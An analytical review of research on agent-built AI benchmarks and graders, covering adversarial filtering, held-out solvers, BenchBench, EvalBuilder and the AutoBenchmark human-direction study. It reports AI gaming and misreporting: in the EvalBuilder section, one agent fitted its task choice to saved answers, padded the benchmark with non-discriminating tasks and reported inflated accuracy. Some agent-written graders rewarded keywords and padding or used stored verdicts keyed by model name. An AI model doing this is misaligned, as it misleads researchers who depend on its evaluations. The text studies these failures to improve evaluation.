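Researchers ran into this problem before agents wrote benchmarks. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a test of natural language inference, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote the examples with a model in the loop, trying to make it fail. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set.

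Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a range of other models on these examples. In the second and third rounds, most of them did no better than guessing, so the examples were hard in general. But RoBERTa-Large, the model people had been trying to fool in those rounds, scored well below guessing because the examples had been selected for its particular mistakes.

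Phang and colleagues then studied the effect systematically by filtering four existing datasets with each of 18 models. The filtering procedure, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representation of the examples. It removes the examples that these classifiers usually get right, and repeats this until few are left to remove. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

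Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this was probably noise, since scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few answers could change a model's place. But models tested on a set filtered with their own base model nearly always fell in the ranking, often by several places, and never rose.

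Filtering also favoured disputed examples. Five people had labelled each example in the two inference datasets, and the stronger the filter, the less the labellers agreed on the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filtering models could reduce the unfairness to any one of them. It wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels, because every filter favoured those examples. They advise testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how hard the test is.

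### How held-out solvers help

Testing with a held-out solver follows this advice, because the author agent can't adjust the tasks to mistakes it never sees. In AutoBenchmark, Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, attempts every version, while the more expensive Claude Opus 5 attempts only the selected one. On the selected version of Rebuttal Bench with detailed direction, Nemotron scored 39.1 and Muse Spark 43.5, so the difficulty wasn't specific to Muse Spark.

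A single score can mislead, because the held-out solver may be stronger or weaker than the solver in the loop. Comparing how much each solver's score changes between the first and last versions is more informative. Suppose the score of the solver in the loop falls from 85 to 45. If the held-out solver's score falls from 70 to 32, the added difficulty is probably general. If it falls only from 70 to 66, most of the added difficulty is specific to the solver in the loop.

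The held-out solver should come from a different model family, since a closely related model may share the weaknesses that the agent has exploited. AutoBenchmark selects a version using Muse Spark's score, so the selection doesn't favor versions on which Nemotron, the held-out solver, scored low by chance. That is no longer true if researchers repeat the whole run until the held-out solver scores low too.

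Like the other solvers, a held-out one also fails tasks that are broken, so the reviews are still needed.

*Benchmark Factory* tested its benchmarks on both new tasks and new models. It had built them for five groups of developers at Meta, using only Claude models to check the expected order. It then froze the search query, instructions, grader and pass mark, and drew between 42 and 150 new tasks for each group. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. In another comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort.

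Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large (p = 0.004 and p = 0.002), and nine of the ten comparisons within groups were in the same direction. In the exception, the two GPT models' results differed on only four of 42 tasks. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own answers in the first comparison. This can't explain the second gap, because both sets of answers came from the same Claude model. The benchmarks can therefore do more than rank a few familiar models, although it took about 550 tasks to establish a gap of five or six points.

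### BenchBench: comparing the models that write tests

A panel of solvers can also show which models write good questions. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know and believe). Some of the nine question sets were in Chinese, and some involved pictures. Two more models wrote questions for computer science in English. Each writer received a summary of an existing benchmark's topics and quotas for difficulty and format, and produced about 300 questions per set. The writers saw no solver results, so the experiment measures their first drafts.

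Ten models answered the questions, or twelve for computer science in English. Programs graded most of the answers, and a model graded the 22% that were open-ended or had a complex format. Automatic checks and a model reviewer removed questions with formatting faults, ambiguities or wrong answer keys. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 remained. The share removed is the broken rate:

broken rate = 1 − (questions kept ÷ questions written).

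Zheng and colleagues measure a question's discrimination by correlating success on it with each model's score on the other questions. Suppose four models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on the other questions. If only the two best models answer the question correctly, its discrimination is 0.95. If only the best and the worst do, it is 0. If only the two worst do, it is −0.95, and someone should check the answer key.

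| Writer | Broken rate | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Writers with more broken questions tended to have lower discrimination on the questions that survived the filter (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many questions look hard because they are ambiguous or wrong. This is plausible, since the filter won't catch every fault and the faults it misses add noise. But the correlation rests on the six writers in the table. If the two quantities were unrelated, a sample of six would still show a correlation at least this strong almost one time in five. Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation shrinks to −0.15.

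The ranking of the writers also depended on the subject. Qwen3-Next, last in the table, had the highest discrimination of the six on computer science in Chinese, at 0.434, with a broken rate of 5%.

Skill at writing questions was only loosely related to skill at answering them. Zheng and colleagues combined discrimination, the broken rate and the share of questions with negative discrimination into one index, which had a rank correlation of 0.37 with answering strength. At most eight models both wrote and answered questions, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. When choosing an author agent, it is therefore safer to test candidates on the subject in question than to pick the model with the best scores elsewhere.

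Two people checked a sample of 150 questions and both completed their ratings for 146. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of these, or 3.4%, but they agreed on only one of the five. Their verdicts matched on 97.3% of the questions, nearly all of which were questions in which neither found a fatal flaw. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The two raters agreed less than chance would predict on how ambiguous the questions were. The sample was too small to show whether writers with a high automatic broken rate produced more of the flaws that people noticed.

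In the same data, models did not consistently do better on questions from their own family. In English computer science, the GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on GPT's questions than on the others, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. Claude's questions were somewhat harder for the whole panel, which may explain part of that difference. A test may therefore be easier or harder for models from the family that wrote it than for other models. Nobody can predict which, and this is another reason to hold out models from several families.

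### EvalBuilder: a cheap substitute for an expensive test

*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a known target, whereas BenchBench has no known right score for a new set of questions. An agent has 16 hours to build a small benchmark that ranks models in the same order as an expensive one, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1. It writes about 50 new tasks and a grader. The agent gets the expensive benchmark's scores and solver records for seven visible models, and can run its tasks on those models any number of times. Three other models are held out.

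After the agent submits, the researchers collect fresh answers from all ten models and compute the pairwise accuracy, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order:

PAcc = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[(r̂ₘ − r̂ₙ)(rₘ − rₙ) > 0].

Here r is a model's score on the expensive benchmark, r̂ is its score on the cheap one, and P is the set of model pairs whose scores differ on the expensive benchmark. The bracket is 1 if both differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Suppose models A, B and C score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50 on the expensive benchmark and 0.60, 0.65 and 0.40 on the cheap one. The cheap benchmark correctly ranks A and B above C but wrongly ranks B above A, so its pairwise accuracy is 2/3. A tie between A and B on the cheap benchmark would also have counted as an error. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average.

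Five agents each built one substitute for each benchmark. In the table, "held-out" refers to all pairs with at least one held-out model.

| Author agent | Terminal-Bench, visible | Terminal-Bench, held-out | SWE-bench, visible | SWE-bench, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
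| GLM-5.2 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Over the ten runs, the average is 0.56 for visible pairs and 0.51 for held-out pairs, barely better than chance. Some pairs may be so close on the expensive benchmark that their order is partly luck and no substitute could reproduce it reliably. Each cell is also based on only 20 to 24 pairs from a single run. Even so, none of the agents came close to building a benchmark that could replace the original.

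DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench Verified suffered from luck and tuning. Most of the agent's first tasks were too easy to separate the models, so it wrote a larger pool and picked nine tasks on which the visible models' scores happened to match the target order. The system rejected this version for having too few tasks. The agent then added 31 tasks on which, by its own account, all the visible models scored the same, which satisfied the minimum without affecting the ranking. The resulting 40-task version and the 50-task version it finally submitted both had a pairwise accuracy of 0.90 on the answers the agent had saved.

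With fresh answers from the same seven models, accuracy fell to 0.55. The tasks and the grader hadn't changed, so the agent had largely fitted its choice of tasks to one set of answers. On pairs with a held-out model, accuracy was 0.32. The agent's own report, read alone, suggested an excellent benchmark.

Fresh answers are of little use if the grader doesn't assess them properly. In GPT-5.4's substitute for SWE-bench, the grader scored answers on keywords, signs of code and tests, and length. It gave high scores to answers that Zhu and colleagues made from the right keywords, a function that does nothing, and padding. In GPT-5.4's substitute for Terminal-Bench, the grader had rules for only some of the tasks. On the others, including one that asked for a program to merge overlapping intervals, every non-empty answer got 0.1.

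Claude Opus 4.7's grader for the SWE-bench substitute stored earlier verdicts by task and model name, and used them to lower some scores without checking whether the answer had changed. The visible models could therefore lose marks for old answers, while the held-out models had no stored verdicts and lost none. If the held-out models were mostly stronger, this would have helped the benchmark rank them correctly against the visible ones and inflated the 0.68 in the table. The three held-out models also tied with one another, so the benchmark got none of the comparisons between them right. Before a final test, someone should delete the stored verdicts and hide the models' names from the grader.

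The identity of the held-out models needs checking too. In one GPT-5.4 run, requests for the visible model Kimi K2.5 went to Kimi K2.6, which was supposed to be held out.

### Agreement with an older benchmark

Zhu and colleagues wanted a substitute for an old benchmark, so they could use that benchmark as the standard. Others report agreement with an old benchmark as general evidence of quality. For example, BenchMaker, another automatic generator, produced a test whose scores correlated at about 0.97 with those on MMLU-Pro, an established multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

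A correlation this high can hide many wrong comparisons if the models range from very weak to very strong. Suppose six models score 30, 32, 34, 80, 82 and 84 on the old test and 34, 32, 30, 84, 82 and 80 on the new one. The correlation is 0.99, but the new test reverses the order within each group of three, so it gets 6 of the 15 pairs wrong, for a pairwise accuracy of 0.60. Someone using the new test to choose the best model would pick the one that came third on the old test.

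Perfect agreement with an established benchmark wouldn't show that a new benchmark measures a distinct ability. Large, recent models tend to be better than small, old ones at almost everything, so a spelling test and a chemistry test could rank them in much the same order. If Rebuttal Bench agreed closely with MMLU-Pro, it might be measuring general ability rather than anything specific to judging rebuttals. Disagreement could mean that it measures something new or that its answer key is wrong.

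An experiment in *Benchmark Factory* shows that a grader can rank models correctly without looking at their code. The researchers replaced the grader with one that read only the solver's account of its own work. Its average scores still placed the stronger model above the weaker one in all five pairs. The acceptance rule rejected this grader only because nearly every solver passed, and would have accepted it with a pass mark of 94 out of 100.

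Requiring models to score in the expected order can also rule out real findings, because a model that is weaker overall may be better at the ability being tested. The same researchers had expected Claude Opus 4.6 to beat Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet did at least as well according to three graders and a check that ran the code, so they changed their expectation and kept the tasks.

A better test of a new construct is to change the ability itself and see whether the score changes too. When a coding agent was told to make no edits and then claim success, its pass rate fell from 76% to 0%. The rate fell to 66% when the agent was told to narrate its work in Early Modern English, which shouldn't affect the code, but with only 38 tasks this drop could easily be chance.

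The reverse test removes the need for the ability. In the first round of the gauge example, the instruction gave the move and its size, and every attempt returned 200 centimetres. The failures in the third round therefore didn't come from the arithmetic.

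## How much human direction improved benchmarks in the AutoBenchmark experiment

Li and colleagues used AutoBenchmark to test how much human direction changes the benchmark an author agent creates. Solvers scored far lower when a person gave the agent detailed direction or mid-run advice, but a single sentence of direction usually made little difference.

One of the researchers, Jason Weston, had already argued in a 2025 paper with Jakob Foerster that agents get the strongest and safest results when they work with human researchers, an approach they call co-improvement.

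### The runs

Muse Spark 1.1 was the author agent, grader and quality reviewer in every run. It was also one of the two solvers, and the weaker Muse Glimmer was the other. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 were held out. Each run went through ten versions of a ten-task benchmark, and each solver attempted each task once.

| Human input | What people supplied | Where Li and colleagues tried it |
|---|---|---|
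| None | Only the general rules that every run gets | One run, on a topic the agent chose |
| One-sentence direction | A stated aim | Rebuttal Bench and Graveyard Bench |
| Detailed direction | A full specification and chosen grounding material | Rebuttal Bench and Graveyard Bench |
| Mid-run direction | Three instructions after the fifth version | One of two continuations of SilentTrain Bench |

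To get human direction mid-run, the pipeline pauses after finishing a version and prepares a packet for a person. The packet lists each task's score, the number of actions and tool calls, the criteria the solvers missed and the review verdicts, and it points to the full attempts. The pipeline saves the person's written response as a file that the next author session can read but not edit, and the agent makes every change to the tasks itself.

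### Scores by level of direction

These are the scores on the selected versions, out of 100:

| Benchmark | Direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own topic | None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | at least 76.2 | at least 70.2 | 75.4 | 90.7 |
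| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 43.5 to 62 | 37.5 to 56 | 52 | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues plot the two Muse models' scores on Graveyard Bench but don't give the numbers, so the limits in the table come from two of their statements. One sentence of human direction lowered scores by up to 13.8 points compared with the no-direction run, and detailed direction lowered them by 28 to 46.5 points.

On Rebuttal Bench, one sentence of human direction changed scores little for the three solvers that attempted every version. Compared with the no-direction run, Muse Spark scored 5.6 points lower, Muse Glimmer 0.3 points lower and Nemotron 1 point higher. Scores with detailed direction were lower than with one sentence by 40.9 points for Muse Spark, 32.5 for Muse Glimmer and 41.9 for Nemotron. Muse Spark's drop is equivalent to four whole tasks. On Graveyard Bench, Nemotron's score fell from 75.4 with one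 sentence to 52 with detailed direction, and the limits in the table imply a fall of at least 14 points for each of the other two.

Li and colleagues conclude that early direction helps only when it is concrete. The scores of Claude Opus 5, the strongest solver, don't fit this so neatly. The model scored 14.9 points lower on Rebuttal Bench, which was built from one sentence of direction, than on the topic the agent chose itself. Detailed direction lowered its score by another 17.2 points, so the one sentence had nearly as large an effect.

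However, the one-sentence version may not have been harder in a useful way. All four solvers scored between 81 and 84.4 on it, whereas Opus 5 scored 18 points higher than Nemotron on the agent's own topic. When a strong model and a much weaker one lose the same share of the marks, the cause may be a debatable answer key or a criterion that can't be met.

### Advice partway through a run

By the fifth version of SilentTrain Bench, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two. One copy continued without help, and the other received three instructions:

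- Give the solver a job that takes several hours.
- Build each environment from the complete files in the grounding material. The agent had been using excerpts.
- Grade the repair by testing how the program behaves, compared with its original buggy behaviour. The agent had been using a checking program with fixed rules.

| | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 88.1 | 85.6 | 83.8 |
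| With advice | 64.2 | 54.2 | 48.8 |
| Difference | 23.9 | 31.4 | 35.0 |

This is the best-controlled comparison in the experiment, because both copies have the same topic and the same first five versions. The gap is widest for Nemotron, a held-out solver, so the agent didn't just find tasks that are hard for Muse Spark in particular. The three solvers' scores also spanned 15.4 points with advice, compared with 4.3 without it.

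Li and colleagues split the run because it appeared to have stalled, so the result doesn't show whether the same advice would help a run that was still making progress. The copy without advice did improve a little, from above 92 to 88.1. They also didn't try a third copy with advice from a model, which could have shown whether the advice had to come from a person.

None of the three instructions concerns what to measure, yet the paper's abstract places the human role "particularly in the ideation phase". In the one-sentence runs, people supplied only the idea, and those runs changed the scores least. These results count against the abstract's claim if ideation means choosing a topic, and support it only if ideation includes specifying the tasks and choosing the material.

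The instructions are also general enough to reuse. A person found the fault in this run, but someone could add "build from complete files" and "test behaviour" to the rules that every run starts with, so that later runs benefit without a person repeating the advice.

### Whether chance could explain the gaps

If single-task scores again have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two ten-task averages has a standard error of 30 × √(2/10), or about 13 points. Nemotron's fall of 41.9 points on Rebuttal Bench is about three times that. Scores would vary most if every task scored either 0 or 100, and even then the standard error of the difference between these two averages would be about 20 points, roughly half the fall.

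Opus 5's results are less certain. Its score fell by 17.2 points on Rebuttal Bench and 6.3 points on Graveyard Bench when human direction went from one sentence to detailed, but either drop could be due to chance.

This calculation accounts for chance variation in the tasks and attempts, but not for variation between runs. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, and a second run with the same detailed direction might have produced a much easier benchmark. The seven selected benchmarks give some evidence that human input did make benchmarks harder. Nemotron scored 39.1, 48.8 and 52 on the three that received the most human input for their topic, and between 75.4 and 83.8 on the other four. If human input made no difference, those three benchmarks would have the three lowest scores one time in 35. This probability is rough because the two SilentTrain benchmarks share their early versions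 and topics were not assigned at random.

Selection on Muse Spark's lowest score exaggerates that model's own falls somewhat, but it doesn't affect Nemotron or Opus 5 in the same way.

### The no-direction run as a baseline

Only one run had no human direction, and the agent chose the topic for that run. Its scores therefore differ from those on Rebuttal Bench for at least two reasons, the direction and the subject. Li and colleagues still use this run as the baseline for both human-directed topics. The smallest gain they report for detailed direction, 28 points, is the difference between Nemotron's score of 80 on the agent's topic and its score of 52 on Graveyard Bench. If the agent had chosen a harder subject, all the reported gains would have been smaller, even if the human-directed benchmarks were the same.

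The one-sentence runs make a better baseline, because a person chose the topic both in those runs and in the runs with detailed direction. Compared with the one-sentence runs, detailed direction lowered Nemotron's score by 41.9 points on Rebuttal Bench and 23.4 on Graveyard Bench, so the main result still holds. The experiment can't provide an estimate of how much people contributed by choosing the topic, because no agent-chosen topic received detailed direction.

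The "no direction" condition also included a good deal of human work, because people wrote the rules that make the agent compare three designs, keep its sources and satisfy five review criteria. An agent given only a request for a hard benchmark might have done worse. If so, the experiment understates the human contribution.

### Specification and material

Detailed direction gave the agent both a full specification and grounding material that people had chosen. Li and colleagues credit the material, writing that "curating the material it works from yields a substantially harder benchmark". But they did not test the chosen material with a one-sentence aim, or the specification without the chosen material.

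The material probably gave the agent little that it couldn't have found itself, because the agent can search public web pages in every run, and the peer reviews, trial registry and replication results behind these two benchmarks are largely public. A person's choice of material may still have helped by pointing the agent to records with suitable cases, or by sparing it a poor search.

SilentTrain Bench suggests that good material isn't enough. The agent presumably already had the complete files, since the second instruction told it to use the ones in its grounding material. It had cut them down to excerpts, and Muse Spark scored above 92 on the resulting tasks. Scores fell only after a person told the agent what to do with the files. This suggests that the specification is the more important part of detailed direction, but the evidence is indirect and comes from a different topic.

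To copy the method, a team needs someone who knows the literature to choose the material, though they could do this once for many benchmarks. The team also needs someone who can foresee how a task will become too easy, and that person has to write a specification for each new construct.

### A change of grader in the middle of the comparison

The third SilentTrain instruction changed the marking as well as the tasks, so the fall in scores doesn't measure added difficulty alone. In the sample task from the advised run, a hidden test and a model both grade the answer. The model gives the correctness of the repair a weight of 2, evidence that the solver ran a meaningful test a weight of 1, and the focus of the patch a weight of 1. A solver that repaired the bug perfectly but ran no test could lose up to a quarter of the marks that the model awards. The earlier checking program might have given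 the same work full marks.

The effect could also be the opposite, because tests of behaviour accept any repair that works, including some that a program with fixed rules wouldn't recognise. Nobody can tell whether the new marking made Muse Spark's 23.9-point gap larger or smaller, or by how much, without regrading the old answers under the new rules.

The paper also gives two different accounts of the advice. The main text lists a multi-hour job as the first instruction, while the appendix, which describes the changes visible in the sample task, lists a requirement to submit a validation that the solver has actually run. That requirement is partly a marking rule, so two of the three changes may have affected how answers score.

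The new grader better measures the ability to repair silent bugs, because a model with that ability should be able to show that its repair works. This improvement to the benchmark counts in favour of human advice.

### Were the harder benchmarks better?

Li and colleagues treat a lower score on an accepted version as an improvement, writing that the direction in the one-sentence runs "improves (lowers) the score". This interpretation depends on the reviews removing versions that are hard for bad reasons, but a model carried out the reviews, and its error rate is unknown.

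*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) sets a broader standard. Tasks should have real business or industrial value, domain experts should write or specify them, and the results should help diagnose failures as well as give an average. Tasks should also be neither too easy nor too hard for the best current models. The detailed Rebuttal Bench does well on difficulty, with scores of 39 to 66, but we can't tell from those scores whether it meets the other conditions.

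In Rebuttal Bench's red nucleus task, a solver can lose points for a debatable reason. The task has seven grading criteria worth 8.5 points in total, and six of them are all-or-nothing. A solver that agrees with the satisfied reviewer and marks all three concerns as resolved loses 2 points for its verdicts and 1 for not resisting the reviewer's authority. That is 35% of the marks for what may be a single scientific disagreement with the answer key. Li and colleagues don't say whether this task comes from the one-sentence or the detailed run. If the detailed version is full of such criteria, part of its difficulty is guessing the standard that Muse Spark applied when it wrote the key.

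The held-out solvers provide a way to check this that doesn't rely on the reviews. If detailed direction had mainly produced impossible or arbitrary tasks, Opus 5 would have lost about as much as Nemotron, and the gap between them would have stayed the same or shrunk. It grew on both topics:

| Benchmark | Direction | Opus 5's lead over Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own topic | None | 18.0 |
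| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 2.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 26.8 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 15.3 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 32.4 |

Opus 5 earned 65.9% of the marks on the detailed Rebuttal Bench, so at most 34.1% were unattainable, provided that Muse Spark graded the answers correctly. Muse Spark itself missed 56.5% of the marks, so at least 22.4 percentage points of what it missed was attainable. By the same reasoning, at most 15.6% of the marks on the detailed Graveyard Bench were unattainable.

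This is better evidence of quality than the low scores, because a benchmark is supposed to separate strong models from weak ones. But it comes from only one attempt per task, and it doesn't show what the stronger model is better at. Opus 5 might lead because it judges rebuttals better or because it follows long formatting instructions more carefully.

Graveyard Bench looks less impressive as a test of the best models. Opus 5 scored 84.4 on the version built with detailed direction, higher than its 83.1 on the version of Rebuttal Bench built from one sentence. So a detailed specification and chosen material don't guarantee a hard test, at least for a solver stronger than the ones in the loop. The sample task gives the solver both the idea and the trial that tested it, which would make it easy for a model that reads carefully. If the detailed version has many tasks like it, the agent didn't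 follow the specification closely, and the 84.4 reflects that more than the value of the direction.

Agents can look much better when their benchmarks are judged by ratings instead of solver scores. For *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated benchmarks for scientific agents from 1 to 5 on whether the answers are checkable, how useful the tasks are, and how well they fit an agent's work. Both judges gave agent-generated benchmarks higher averages than human-curated ones in all three fields. These results weaken any general claim that good benchmarks still need a person, but they don't contradict Li and colleagues, who never compared an agent's benchmark with one made by people.

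One of the two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also written the benchmarks with the highest ratings. The judges worked from the questions and data files, so they could assess whether a question was clear, but wrong answer keys were hard to detect. The averages also hide large differences between criteria. One human-curated benchmark scored 4.76 for checkable answers but averaged only 2.54, because it scored 1.49 for usefulness and 1.39 for fit. Someone who cares most about correct scoring might prefer that benchmark to one with a higher average.

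### What people did and how long it took

In Li and colleagues' experiment, people directed the agent at the start or partway through, and Muse Spark judged the finished benchmarks. No person reviewed them, so the experiment tests human direction but can't show what human quality reviewers would add. For *Benchmark Factory*, engineers rated a 5% sample of the tasks on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.3 for task quality and 2.6 for the grader's verdicts. Similar ratings for Rebuttal Bench would show whether detailed direction made its tasks sounder or only harder.

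No group built a benchmark without the agent. The experiment compared an agent with more help to an agent with less, so it doesn't show whether a person working with an agent does better than a person alone. Anthropic's study of agents that do alignment research did include a human-only group, made up of 28 researchers who had up to eight hours. That study found that starting the agents from human ideas didn't help.

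Li and colleagues also don't report how many hours people spent writing the specifications, choosing the material, or reading solver attempts before giving the three instructions. The scores alone can't show how much human work went into the fall of about 40 points on Rebuttal Bench. An afternoon of detailed direction would be little work for such a large effect, but if it took several weeks, the researchers may have done most of the design themselves and left the agent to turn it into ten working tasks.

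The skill of the people giving direction matters too. Li and colleagues gave the SilentTrain advice themselves, and they knew the pipeline, its solvers and its usual failures. A biologist or lawyer who wanted a benchmark in their own field might have chosen better material but missed that the agent was testing excerpts instead of complete files.

### Would another author agent need as much help?

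Muse Spark 1.1 was the only author agent, and it may be unusually weak at revising its own work. Li and colleagues also compared three models at revising the criteria for judging academic writing. Averaged over three repetitions, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K2.6 arrived at criteria that favoured the human text, while Muse Spark 1.1 struggled. An author agent does similar work when it uses one version's results to decide what to change in the next, so a different model might have got further without a person. The paper also tests two newer Meta models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, on detecting cheating in research runs, but not as author agents.

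*AutoDataBench* (2026) suggests that the problem affects more than one model. Five agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, wrote tasks for a target model after studying records of its behaviour. All scored below 0.20 out of 1. Between 75% and 85% of their submissions failed on difficulty, before quality was considered. The agents could identify a weakness and write a task about it, but they usually failed to write one that the target model solves only some of the time. Only 14.6% of Qwen3.8-Max's submissions fell in the required difficulty range, but all seven of those passed the next check and averaged 0.952 for quality.

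AutoDataBench needs useful training tasks, which the model must sometimes solve, while AutoBenchmark aims for the lowest model score on a benchmark that passes review. The ranking of the five agents in AutoDataBench changed so much between its three subject areas that a test in any one area would have supported a conclusion that the other two contradict. AutoBenchmark's result without human direction is more exposed to this problem because it comes from one agent in one area. Still, all five agents had trouble controlling difficulty, which makes it less likely that Muse Spark's near-saturated benchmark was due to something specific to that model.

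## Other comparisons of people, agents and the two together

To show that people and agents should build benchmarks together, researchers would have to compare the pair with an agent alone and with a person alone. The AutoBenchmark experiment did not make the second comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the term "human augmentation" for a pair that beats the person alone and "synergy" for a pair that beats either one alone.

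Suppose a person scores 50 alone, an agent scores 70 alone, and together they score 65. A study without an agent-only group would measure the 15-point gain from adding the agent, but not the 5-point loss from adding the person.

### Developer feedback in BenchAgents

*BenchAgents*, the 2024 system that divides benchmark construction among several agents, lets developers correct the work at every stage. They write the task description, then edit the agents' plans and the code and prompts that generate, check and score the tasks. The researchers used it with GPT-4o agents to build two benchmarks of 2,000 tasks each, one on finding meeting times and one on writing long texts under constraints.

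To measure the feedback, they counted the single-character changes between the agents' version and the edited one, then divided by the length of the text:

| What the agents wrote | Changed by developers, meeting times | Changed by developers, long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for generating tasks | 34% | 2% |
| Code for generating tasks | 14% | 15% |
| Plan for checking tasks | 41% | 15% |
| Code for checking tasks | 34% | 5% |
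| Plan for scoring answers | 0% | 25% |
| Code for scoring answers | 25% | 8% |

The researchers attribute the meeting tasks' better quality to heavier editing. Between 93% and 99% of these tasks passed each automatic check, compared with 73% to 94% of the writing tasks. But the difference in subject may also matter, because a program can work out whether a free slot exists, while a model has to judge whether a list of writing constraints contradicts itself. Developers gave feedback on both benchmarks, so there was no agent-only group for comparison, and the effect of the feedback on quality was not measured.

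The paper also records who proposed each scheduling constraint. The agent proposed that the meeting be on a weekday, or before or after a certain hour. Developers added the rule that it must take the first slot that meets all the other conditions, and the tested models did consistently badly on tasks with this rule. So in at least one case, people added a difficult constraint that a 2024 model had not proposed.

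### An expert and an agent build the same grader

A grader is only one part of a benchmark, but it gives a cleaner comparison because researchers can test it against human labels. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The grader reads the record of an attempt, including screenshots, and decides whether the agent did what the user asked.

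They scored each version by its agreement with human labels on 140 attempts, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The human expert, Rosset, reached a kappa of about 0.7 after 32 experiments over three weeks. A grader would have that kappa if it agreed with people on 85% of attempts and would agree on 50% by chance (0.35 ÷ 0.5). An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day. The paper describes this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7.

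However, the agent's result relied on a good deal of the expert's work. The researchers removed the expert's 2,000 lines of prompts but left about 3,000 lines of code and gave the agent the expert's design principles. The 5% doesn't include the time the expert's work took. An agent given only a description of the problem would probably have done worse.

The measure may also have favoured the expert. The people who labelled the 140 attempts followed the study's own guidelines on what counts as success, so a grader scored well by judging attempts the same way.

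The expert's largest gains came from general rules. After seeing the grader fail many attempts over minor issues, such as a claim that most courses on a website are free to audit, the expert told it to separate nitpicks from critical failures. The agent mostly adjusted a threshold or reworded a criterion to fix one case at a time. This may be partly because the set-up automatically undid any change that made the grader accept more failed attempts. Redesigns often make something worse before they improve the whole, and this rule would have stopped them at the first step.

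In a third condition, the agent started from the expert's best prompts, and its grader surpassed the expert's best result. Rosset and colleagues conclude that people find the main design ideas and agents are good at fine-tuning them. That conclusion fits the order of the work, since the agent refined prompts the expert had already written. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because identical prompts gave kappas between 0.64 and 0.71 on different runs, and the agent tuned its grader on the same 140 attempts used to evaluate it. The expert also didn't get extra time to continue alone, so some of the gain may come from the additional work rather than from combining the expert and the agent.

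### Wrong graders and wrong labels

Rosset and colleagues also compared their grader with existing benchmarks' own graders. On WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, the original grader counted 74.6% of the attempts by a small model, Fara-7B, as successes, while theirs counted 37.9%. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%.

Some of this gap arises because the new grader is strict and rejects about a third of the attempts that people consider successful. Comparing both graders with human labels is a fairer test. In two sets of attempts, WebVoyager's grader passed 45% and 60% of those that people had labelled as failures, while the new grader passed 1% and 8%. With a newer model, WebVoyager's grader passed only 10% of the failures in the first set, but it rejected 44% of the successful attempts, up from 24%.

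An earlier version of the researchers' own grader had the opposite fault of inventing requirements. One task was to find a concert on an events website and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old criteria also required the ticket price and links to the pages, which the user had not requested. The attempt failed with 5 out of 9 under those criteria, but passed with 5 out of 6 when the criteria were drawn only from the request.

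The human labels had errors too. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts from AgentRewardBench that experts had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them failures. In one, the solver had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. The recheck used the study's own definition of success, so a few of the eight could be disagreements about that definition rather than labelling errors.

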